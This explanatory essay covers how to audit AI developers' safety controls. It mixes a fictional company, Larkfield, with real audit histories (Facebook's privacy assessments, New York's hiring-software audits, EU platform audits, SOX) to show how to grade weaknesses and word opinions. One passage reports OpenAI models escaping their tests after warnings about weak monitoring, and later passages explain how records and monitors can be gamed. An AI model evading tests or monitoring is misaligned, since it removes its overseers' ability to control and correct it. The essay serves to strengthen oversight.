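Inspectors can use the same technology. A model can compare a sixty-page policy with a year of deployment logs and list every apparent contradiction, or draft twenty objections to a safety case for a human dissenter to sort through. Previously, neither was practical for every release. This helps less if the same model wrote the safety case, since it may miss the same things again, so inspectors would do better to use a model from another company.

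Drafting with a model is not misconduct, and it may help an engineer who writes poorly give a clearer account, but a person should have checked the text and be able to defend it. An inspector can ask the named author to explain the three most serious risks without looking at the document, and to say why the team rejected an obvious alternative. The inspector can also pick a few factual statements and trace each to evidence a model could not have generated, such as raw test output whose fingerprint an outsider received on the day of the test.

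### What writing things down is good for

Critics of paperwork can underestimate what happens without it. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety failures in England's health service, attributes "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail to making safety management a legal requirement and part of each organisation's formal structure. Better engineering must explain some of the improvement, but these industries have had decades to abandon their formal systems and have kept them.

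Filling in a form can expose a gap before anyone reads the answers. Suppose Larkfield's release form has a field for who can withdraw the model on a Sunday night. If nobody knows what to enter, the company has found a gap it could have missed in conversation, where people would have accepted "the on-call team" as an answer.

Written objections also leave a record. Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The emails did not change that decision, which supports the critics. But reporters could read them afterwards, and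 an auditor with access to internal messages might have found them before the escape. If the employees had only spoken to executives, the executives could later have denied it.

Records make it possible to assign blame fairly, which gives people a reason to take care. *The Nimrod Review* criticised eight managers at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry's project team for their part in the safety case. Without records, Haddon-Cave could hardly have worked out who had left which hazard open, or who had approved reports without reading them. But people who fear blame write defensively. Staff at Larkfield might add so many warnings to each report that the head of safety can't tell which one matters.

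Deception is also riskier in writing. A manager who says "we tested it" can later claim a misunderstanding, but one who enters a false test result has to make it match the deployment log, the computing records and the messages of everyone who supposedly took part. A language model can write the false report but cannot easily change records that other people hold.

### Telling useful records from decorative ones

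An inspector learns most about a document by asking what somebody did differently because of it. If Larkfield can point to a release that it delayed after a risk assessment, the assessments have some influence. If 240 change forms and six safety cases never altered anything, the products may all have been good, or nobody may be reading the forms, and planting a fault would help to show which.

An inspector can test a risk assessment by replacing the model's name with another model's. If no statement becomes false, the assessment probably wasn't written about either model. A hazard list is suspicious if every item is closed on the day of release, every time, since real projects usually go ahead with something unresolved. Larkfield's file system may also record who opened a document and when. If an executive approved a ninety-page safety case four minutes after first opening it, the inspector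 should find out whose judgement the executive relied on.

People who do the work should recognise what the documents describe. Most of the crew members at the Nimrod's base had never heard of the safety case. At Larkfield, the inspector could ask an on-call engineer to find the procedure for withdrawing a model and follow it on a test system. If the engineer ignores the manual and uses a colleague's script, the script is the real control, and the inspector should examine it. The inspector could also check whether anyone revised the risk assessment after the last incident, or whether it still rates that incident as unlikely.

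A company that knows about these checks can prepare for them by leaving a minor hazard open for show or arranging for a review to catch a harmless mistake. So the inspector should ask what the company gave up by changing each decision. Larkfield could easily stage a corrected typo, but it is unlikely to have held back a finished model for three weeks, while a competitor released one, just to impress an auditor.

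## What audits of technology companies have caught and missed

The first audits under the Illinois Act are more than a year away, so they have no results to assess yet. But technology companies have paid outsiders to check their promises about privacy, hiring software and illegal content for more than a decade, and listed companies have had their financial controls audited for even longer. In each case, it helps to ask what criterion the auditor applied, what evidence the auditor used, and whether later events supported the conclusion. Where an audit missed something important, at least one condition of auditability was usually absent, and the most common problem was the criteria.

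### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required a "comprehensive privacy program" and an assessment by an outside professional every two years. David Vladeck, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, expected auditors to check that the company kept the commitments in its privacy policy. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

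In its 2017 report, which covered the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The opinion ends with the qualification that it was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

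By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the personal data of 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. The data came through a quiz app that collected information about the friends of people who installed it. Much of the collection happened before the two years PwC assessed, which partly defends its opinion. But Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015, during that period, and a privacy program ought to cover how a company responds to such a discovery. 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC or was required to.

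Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, explained how an assessor could miss so much. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the redacted assessments of Facebook and of Google, which had a similar settlement. Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it, and a process for assessing risks. Evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some staff, and a form for reporting privacy problems was enough to satisfy them. An FTC official had predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The public version of Google's first assessment covered products as different as email and YouTube in 22 pages.

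Gray mainly objects that the assessments were circular, because management stated that its program was reasonable and the assessor relied on that statement to certify the program. The objection is a little unfair to attestation, which always starts from a company's statement, and Google's assessor did report testing each control. Gray herself thinks that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look much like an audit. The bigger problem was that the companies wrote the criteria as well as the statement. Gray quotes a security specialist who said of a similar certificate that the company gets to "design their own high-jump bar". The accounting profession had published detailed privacy principles, but both companies used their own checklists instead.

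Gray also found no sign that the assessors had mapped where personal data went. Such a map lists what a company collects, where it stores the information and who receives it. Facebook's would have shown data about users' friends going to the makers of outside apps, and an assessor who saw this might have asked what the app makers did with the data. Gray had only redacted copies, so the full reports may have contained more.

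Vague terms in the settlement caused a separate problem. In June 2018, the New York Times reported that Facebook had given phone and device makers special access to profile information, including data about friends who believed they had blocked that sharing. Facebook argued that these companies were "service providers", which the settlement exempted. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes the question as a legal debate. An assessor who accepted Facebook's definition would have had no violation to report.

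In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken the 2012 order. The settlement requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests rather than rely mainly on management's statements. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. These changes address Gray's criticisms of the evidence and some of the doubts about independence.

Facebook had also faced a more demanding inspection by Ireland's data protection regulator, which Gray notes reviewed the company in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes. The Irish inspectors had legal powers and did not need Facebook to approve their questions. They were applying different law, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an outsider could find plenty to correct at Facebook.

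### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

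Any competent person with the data can repeat this calculation. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can comply by publishing it. The employer may still face a claim under discrimination law. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out some historical data if the published summary discloses this.

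The law's greatest weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define as tools whose output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer can therefore skip the audit by concluding that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true.

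For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, since many may have used no such tool or decided theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios of at least 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't have to publish.

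The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. The state Comptroller's auditors examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. In a review of 32 companies, the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances were only potential because the auditors could not see inside the companies either.

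The Comptroller's review was valuable because the auditors repeated work the department had already done, much as independent engineers repeated auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat. Without the review, one violation among 32 companies would have looked like good compliance. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of them.

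Enforcement will still be difficult to improve without a complete list of employers that use these tools, because inspectors can only check those that volunteer, advertise their software or attract a complaint. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit firm, identify data reliability as another challenge in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). If applicant records are incomplete, an auditor can calculate a ratio correctly and still publish a misleading number.

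### Europe's audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, outsiders know which companies must be audited because the European Commission publicly designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have an independent audit every year. The rules, published by EUR-Lex, require auditors to reach reasonable assurance. For each obligation, the auditor can conclude that the service complied, complied but should make improvements, or did not comply. The companies also publish the reports, so outsiders can count how many obligations each service failed to meet.

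KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines in the second round of audits. KPMG audits some of these companies and has an interest in the audit system looking useful, but others can check its counts against the published reports.

| Conclusions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
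| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 of the 23 companies received a negative overall opinion, and auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. The share of negative overall opinions is much higher than the 6% mainly because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a company had 40 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how badly a platform performed, and readers have to look at the individual conclusions.

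The audits found real failures, most often in how platforms respond to people who report illegal content. Platforms must promptly tell these people what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and auditors reached a negative conclusion on that duty in 43% of the audit reports. Auditors also found late summaries of terms and conditions, missing translations and weak handling of complaints. All of these failures can be judged against fairly clear criteria and leave evidence that an auditor can sample.

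Auditors could sometimes assess a company despite its poor internal controls. Zalando's auditors never considered the clothing retailer's controls sufficient to support an opinion, so they tested its compliance directly, at least in part. Where they couldn't get enough evidence, they declined to reach a conclusion. A careful auditor should do this, although the resulting report may look worse than one from an auditor who accepted a company's policies as proof.

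The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably reflects some improvement, since companies had a year to fix known problems. But four companies joined in the second round, and one of the strictest auditors left.

Auditors have done much less well with the Act's broadest duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a response. For example, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of the three suggested that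 a platform should have assessed a particular feature, because they would first have had to decide what "critical" meant.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) similarly criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law, and notes that platforms defined some of their own compliance benchmarks. If a benchmark is weak, reasonable assurance that a platform met it offers little protection. KPMG also attributes some of the uncertainty to subjective interpretation of these duties and calls for more guidance.

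FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave the only negative conclusions on systemic risks in the first round of audits. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X treated this only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

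X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the European Commission, which was already investigating X, might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations the Commission was investigating. It belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on such obligations in many cases. The law allows a company to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so, but the change removed a critical auditor from the second round.

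The industry group justifies the practice by saying that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. But that could be true of almost any audit, and an auditor can base a conclusion on the available evidence and state its limits. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The practice leaves readers without an independent opinion where a regulator has already found reason for concern. It also produces inconsistent results. KPMG reports that X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

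Solarova and Pecher (2026), who studied selected audit reports on profiling minors, recommendations and targeted advertising, point out that it is still largely unknown how well the audits ensure compliance. The published conclusions show that auditors were more willing to fault a late notification than a poor judgement about risk, and judgements about risk make up much of an AI developer's safety framework.

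### The Delve allegations

Clear criteria do not help if nobody tests the company against them. Delve, a US start-up, sells software to help companies prepare for security audits, including SOC 2 audits, and the accusation against it is that this testing did not happen. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Customers often ask for this report before they trust a supplier with their data.

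In March 2026, a pseudonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using auditors that were fronts for foreign certification firms. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders denied the accusations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign". Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The accusations remain unproven.

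Delve said in *Response to Misleading Claims* that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It said the board minutes and policies in its software were only templates, which customers had to review and correct. It also argued that reports naturally resemble each other when companies use the same standards. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and said that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, stopping any automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free repeat audits.

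By Delve's own account, customers could edit a draft report before the auditors tested the controls. A draft can safely include a description of the company, but the auditor's conclusions should come after the tests. As Delve says, similar wording in two reports would prove little, but identical test results for two very different companies would need explaining. A customer could ask the auditor which cases they sampled and who chose them. The repeat audits could provide better evidence than either side's statements if the new auditors choose their own samples and customers can see the results.

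The commercial pressure extends beyond one company. Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants worry that a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports could reduce the reports' quality and objectivity. AI developers that must have an auditor by a deadline may also look for one that is fast and easy.

### The long record of financial audits

Audits of listed companies' financial controls have the longest record and the best evidence of benefits. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which since 2004 has required larger listed companies to get an outside auditor's opinion on their controls over financial reporting as well as on their accounts. When the accounts turn out to be materially wrong, the company has to publish a correction, called a restatement. Researchers can then check whether anyone had warned about the controls.

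*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies whose restatements could be linked to underlying weaknesses in their internal controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and that share declined over time. A weakness is easier to recognise once somebody has found the error it allowed, so some of the auditors may not have been at fault for missing it. Still, the finding is evidence against relying on a clean opinion on controls as an early warning system.

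Companies may also have had little reason to be candid. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that after restatements, shareholder lawsuits and management changes were more likely at companies that had reported their control weaknesses beforehand than at those that had not. Reporting weak controls may make it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know about them. An AI developer that discloses a weak safeguard before an accident could face the same problem.

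Regulators find many faults in the auditors' work as well. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had failed to obtain enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% the following year. Journal of Accountancy reports another significant decrease in 2025. These failures don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and the percentages probably overstate the failure rate across all audits because inspectors choose many cases for their risk. Still, these auditors have mature standards, professional training and a regulator that may re-examine their files, while AI auditors currently have much less of each.

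Despite these faults, the audits seem to have improved financial reporting. GAO reported in 2013 that companies exempt from the audit of controls generally restated their financial results at a higher rate than companies required to have one. Exempt companies are smaller and may have worse accounting for other reasons, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), by the economist Peter Iliev, provides stronger evidence. Companies with more than $75 million of publicly traded shares had to comply earlier, and those just above that threshold resemble those just below it, so comparing them makes it easier to isolate the effect of the requirements. Iliev found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but it was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The requirements also included management's own assessment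 of the controls, so the audit alone may not explain all of these effects.

Ge, Koester and McVay took a more favorable view of the costs in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017). They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in future earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. These estimates depend on how well the researchers could identify companies with undisclosed weaknesses, but they suggest that an audit can miss many problems and still be worthwhile, because managers repair some controls when they expect an audit and those repairs never appear in the auditor's findings.

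### How AI developers compare

The audits differ in who set the criteria, who chose the auditor, and what a bad result could cost the company:

| Audit | Criteria | Choice of auditor | Possible cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's privacy, under the 2012 settlement | Mostly Facebook's own | Facebook, with FTC approval | A penalty if the FTC showed a breach |
| Hiring software in New York | The city's formula, but employers judge whether it applies | The employer | No fine under this law for a low ratio |
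| Large platforms in the EU | EU law, with some benchmarks from the platforms | The platform | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission finds a breach |
| US financial controls | A framework that most listed companies share | A committee of the board | A lower share price, lawsuits or regulatory action |
| AI developers in Illinois from 2028 | State law and the developer's own framework | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation if the attorney general proves it |

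Illinois's arrangement most resembles Facebook's, because in both cases the company decides the details of how to meet a general legal duty. But the Illinois auditor has a right of access and must assess the controls, so a report that accepts a published policy as proof will be hard to defend. If the framework contains a test with a pass mark, the auditor can repeat it, whereas none of the seven points in Google's privacy assessment had a number that an assessor could recalculate.

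Financial audits are the most encouraging comparison for AI audits but also the least similar. Accountants check transactions that banks, customers and suppliers also record. When an auditor misses an error in the accounts, somebody often finds it within a few years, and the profession can learn from the mistake. An AI developer's weak safeguard may leave no trace until someone exploits it. If no determined attacker ever targeted a dangerous model, nobody would publish a correction that auditors could learn from.

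An AI developer may also replace the audited model before a cycle of audit and correction ends. Facebook's assessments covered two years at a time, and Europe's platforms had a year to correct the faults in their first reports. Repeated audits work well for problems that a company can fix after the first failure, such as late notifications, but they offer less protection against a single catastrophic misuse.

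Famous failures, like research that starts from accidents, are poor evidence of how often audits fail. Journalists went back to PwC's report on Facebook because of Cambridge Analytica, but few people read an old privacy assessment of a company that had no scandal. The European reports and Iliev's comparison avoid some of this bias because they include companies where nothing notable went wrong. Similar research could become possible in Illinois if developers' published summaries list both the faults they corrected during the audit and those that remained at the end.

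## Writing a conclusion no stronger than the evidence

Published audit results are useful only if each conclusion matches the evidence behind it. Larkfield's inspector found no problems in six releases or in a random sample of 59 changes, but twelve other changes never entered the register. Before writing an opinion, the inspector has to decide how serious those omissions are.

### Grading a weakness

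The PCAOB's standard on financial controls uses three grades for flaws in controls. A control has a deficiency if its design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting.

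A weakness's severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be. The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on the likelihood. A second control can make a weakness less severe, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose Larkfield argues that a monthly review of the deployment log makes up for gaps in the register. The review could find an unregistered change, but perhaps not until a month after it reached users, which is too late to prevent harm.

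Several small weaknesses can add up to a material one. Suppose Larkfield relies on a safety test, the head of safety's approval and an automatic check to stop dangerous changes, and each misses one in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three start only when an engineer registers the change, the 12 unregistered changes out of 252 bypassed all three. If dangerous changes go unregistered as often as others, about one in 20 gets through. An inspector who graded each control separately would miss this, so it helps to list all the faults that could contribute to the same harm.

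### No agreed measure of tolerable risk

The financial definitions work because accountants can compare an error with a company's profits or assets. The PCAOB also notes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount recorded in it. The damage from a model that helps someone build a weapon has no comparable limit.

Some safety-critical industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Crossing one shows that a particular harm has become possible, but not how likely it is or how much risk the company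 would accept. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers seldom explain how they combine separate risks, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, into a judgement about the whole model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level as "vague and discretionary". It recommends stating the maximum risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes thresholds for intolerable risk as an emerging area. Illinois law specifies a severity in its definition of catastrophic risk but does not set a tolerable probability.

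For now, auditors will have to write their own scale. They should write it before they see the results and publish it with the report. Larkfield's inspector could call a weakness material if there is a reasonable possibility that an untested model or change reaches users and no other control would stop it from causing a harm named in the company's framework. A late signature on a properly tested change would be an ordinary deficiency. Another auditor might draw the lines elsewhere, so readers can't compare two companies' grades without also comparing the scales.

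### Choosing the opinion

A clean opinion states that the company met the criteria in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), which covers opinions on financial statements, describes three alternatives. A qualified opinion states that the company met the criteria except in some respect, an adverse opinion states that it did not meet them, and a disclaimer states that the auditor gives no opinion. The international standard *ISA 705 (Revised)* has the same three. According to Crowe's *Modified Audit Opinions* (2026), the choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive:

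| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A qualified opinion has to contain the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers "subject to" too weak. If evidence is missing, the exception must be about what that evidence might have shown. For example, an auditor would write "except for any unapproved releases that the March records might have revealed" rather than "except that we could not see the March records", which leaves readers to work out why the records matter.

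The PCAOB is stricter about opinions on controls. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, not a qualified one. If the company restricts the work and the auditor disclaims an opinion, the report must not list the procedures the auditor did perform, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. The report must still describe any material weakness the auditor has found. Restricting the work therefore doesn't let a company hide a weakness the auditor has already found, unless the auditor withdraws and issues no report.

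Mixing these categories can mislead readers. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) labels its opinion "Negative", with "(Qualified)" added, although BDO had not concluded that X broke any obligation. BDO had been unable to assess ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating, and would otherwise have chosen "Positive with comments". It explained why it couldn't reach a conclusion, as the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires. But anyone who saw only the word "negative" would think BDO had found a breach.

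### Three claims that sound alike

The wording of each finding should reveal what the inspector did:

| Wording | Work behind it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Larkfield has a procedure for approving changes." | The inspector read the procedure | Staff may ignore it |
| "Staff followed the procedure in the 59 changes we examined." | The inspector compared a random sample with the records | Other changes may have skipped it, or the procedure may be too weak |
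| "The software blocked an untested model when we tried to publish one." | The inspector attempted it | Another route may be open, or the software may have worked differently last month |

For 14 of X's obligations, BDO assessed only the design of X's processes, because nothing had happened during the year to trigger those obligations. BDO stated that it had not tested how the processes operated.

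Negative findings need the same care. Brundage and colleagues give a model conclusion for their lowest assurance level, in which the auditor reports evaluating the system for three weeks through its ordinary interface and finding "no evidence" that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If the company shortens this to "auditors found that our system cannot assist with cyberattacks", it claims more than the evaluation established. Similarly, the PCAOB forbids auditors to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies, because they were not required to look for them.

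### The opinion on Larkfield

The inspector traces the twelve unregistered changes and learns that engineers published all of them with an emergency script, which skips both the register and the deployment software's check. Eleven adjusted a model's instructions or filters. The twelfth let an assistant that reads customers' private documents send emails. Nobody had tested or approved any of them. The opinion might read:

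> We examined whether Larkfield followed its release rule in 2025, and whether its controls could stop an untested model or change from reaching users. We give reasonable assurance on both. In our opinion, Larkfield's controls were not effective, because engineers could bypass them. This is a material weakness. In our opinion, except for the twelve changes described below, Larkfield followed its release rule in all material respects. All six major releases had a passing test and a valid approval, as did all 59 changes that we chose at random from the 240 in the register. This sample does not rule out as many as ten untested or unapproved changes among the 240. Engineers made twelve other changes without registering them, testing them or getting approval. One of these let a model that reads private documents send emails. We published a harmless dummy model by the same route, and nothing stopped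 it. We did not examine the models' answers in languages other than English, their protection against theft, or their use within the training team. Nobody requested an exception to the rule in 2025, so we have no evidence of how the exception procedure works in practice. We give no opinion on whether Larkfield's models are safe, whether refusing 99% of harmful requests is enough, or whether Larkfield will follow its rule in 2026.

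The twelve changes support two conclusions. The breaches of the rule were limited, since the inspector has a list of them and they make up less than 5% of the year's changes. They are much more serious as evidence about the controls, because any engineer could have used the script for any change. The adverse conclusion, about the controls, comes first because Larkfield would probably prefer to quote the other one.

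The milder conclusion can be challenged because it depends on the inspector's earlier decision that up to 5% of the registered changes could deviate without making the result materially wrong. Ten out of 240 is 4.2%, so the sample falls just within that limit. Someone who thinks even one untested email connection is unacceptable could reasonably want an adverse opinion on both points.

### When the conclusion expires

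An auditor's opinion on financial controls applies to a specified date, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to warn in it that conditions may change and compliance may deteriorate. Larkfield made 252 changes in a year, so conditions there change about once every working day.

Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new review. If every corrected typo did so, no opinion on Larkfield would last a week. The inspector could instead attach a list like this one:

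| Event | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new tool that can send data or run programs | Reviews the test and the approval |
| A change to the deployment software or its list of approved versions | Tries again to publish an untested model |
| A new head of safety, or a new release rule | Checks who can refuse a release |
| A serious incident, or another unregistered change | Suspends the conclusion until a review is complete |
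| Twelve months without any of these | Repeats the audit |

The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the company's controls over software changes still work. Larkfield doesn't qualify yet, because its emergency script is a gap in those controls. An unchanged control can also stop working when its surroundings change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes all amounts are positive and fails once staff begin to enter negative ones. Similarly, a filter that reads only text would miss harmful spoken requests if Larkfield's next model accepted speech.

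Brundage and colleagues want software to continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as a model's settings and behavior, and raise an alert when they drift. Testing at fixed intervals is a cheaper option. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new scheme that combines SOC 2 audits with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so it has an interest in demand for them. Quarterly tests could still miss a dangerous setting that engineers switch on in April and off in May.

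Continuous monitoring requires staff time as well as software, since somebody has to read the alerts. Suppose Larkfield's system raises 200 a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours a day. If staff have time for only 40, they leave about 58,000 unread in a year, and if they choose which to read at random, they will miss a serious alert four times out of five. Larkfield's records would be complete even though nobody had noticed the danger. Before relying on such a system, an auditor should find out how many alerts nobody opened, and plant a few serious ones to see how long staff take to act.

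### Publishing and correcting the report

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Without that statement, Larkfield could announce that auditors found it followed its release rule and leave out the rest. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

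Larkfield can reasonably redact the script's name, the commands that run it, and any harmful requests that got past a model. It should not redact the number of unregistered changes, the grade of the weakness or whether the weakness still exists, because readers need these to judge how serious the problem is. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the auditor can agree to withhold it until Larkfield has made the repair, and set a date when that agreement ends. The published version should also describe what Larkfield removed, as Illinois will require. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) is labeled "Non-Confidential Version", so readers can at least tell that a fuller one exists.

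An auditor may accept responsibility only to certain readers, even when its report is published. BDO wrote that its report was only for X, the European Commission and the national regulator, and that nobody else should use it, even though the law requires X to publish it.

A company should be able to correct factual errors before publication. The European Commission's regulation forbids the audited company to interfere with the report, so the two sides need a procedure that allows corrections without letting the company pressure the auditor. The auditor could first send Larkfield the factual findings without the grades or the opinion. If the draft says the email connection was live for nine days and the logs show six, the auditor should change the number. If Larkfield wants to replace "nobody tested the change" with "testing was informal", it has to produce evidence of a test. Brundage and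 colleagues want auditors to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. If the auditor also keeps the draft, a later reviewer can check whether any finding was softened without new evidence.

### Checking that a repair worked

Larkfield's engineers delete the emergency script and mark the weakness "closed". The PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a standard for checking whether a material weakness still exists, requires much more. Management has to state what the repaired controls should achieve, identify all of those controls, and provide evidence that they work. The auditor then tests their design and operation, and gives an opinion on that weakness alone. A weakness that affects the whole company, such as senior managers routinely overruling safety staff, probably has to wait for the next full audit.

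Larkfield's objective might be that no new or changed model reaches users without a register entry, a passing test and an approval. The auditor checks the design by looking for copies of the script and trying to publish a dummy model by every other known route. The auditor also asks why engineers used the script. If they used it because a safety test takes two weeks, they will probably find another way around the rule unless the test gets faster.

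Checking that the repair works in practice takes longer. Larkfield makes about 21 changes a month. If its engineers were still skipping the register as often as before, there would be about a 36% chance of no unregistered changes in one month, but only about a 5% chance of none in three months. The auditor should therefore compare the register with the deployment log for at least three months before reporting that the repair worked.

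Deleting the script does not make the email connection safe, so Larkfield also has to test or withdraw each of the original twelve changes that is still in use. The auditor should examine the results before removing the weakness from the next report.
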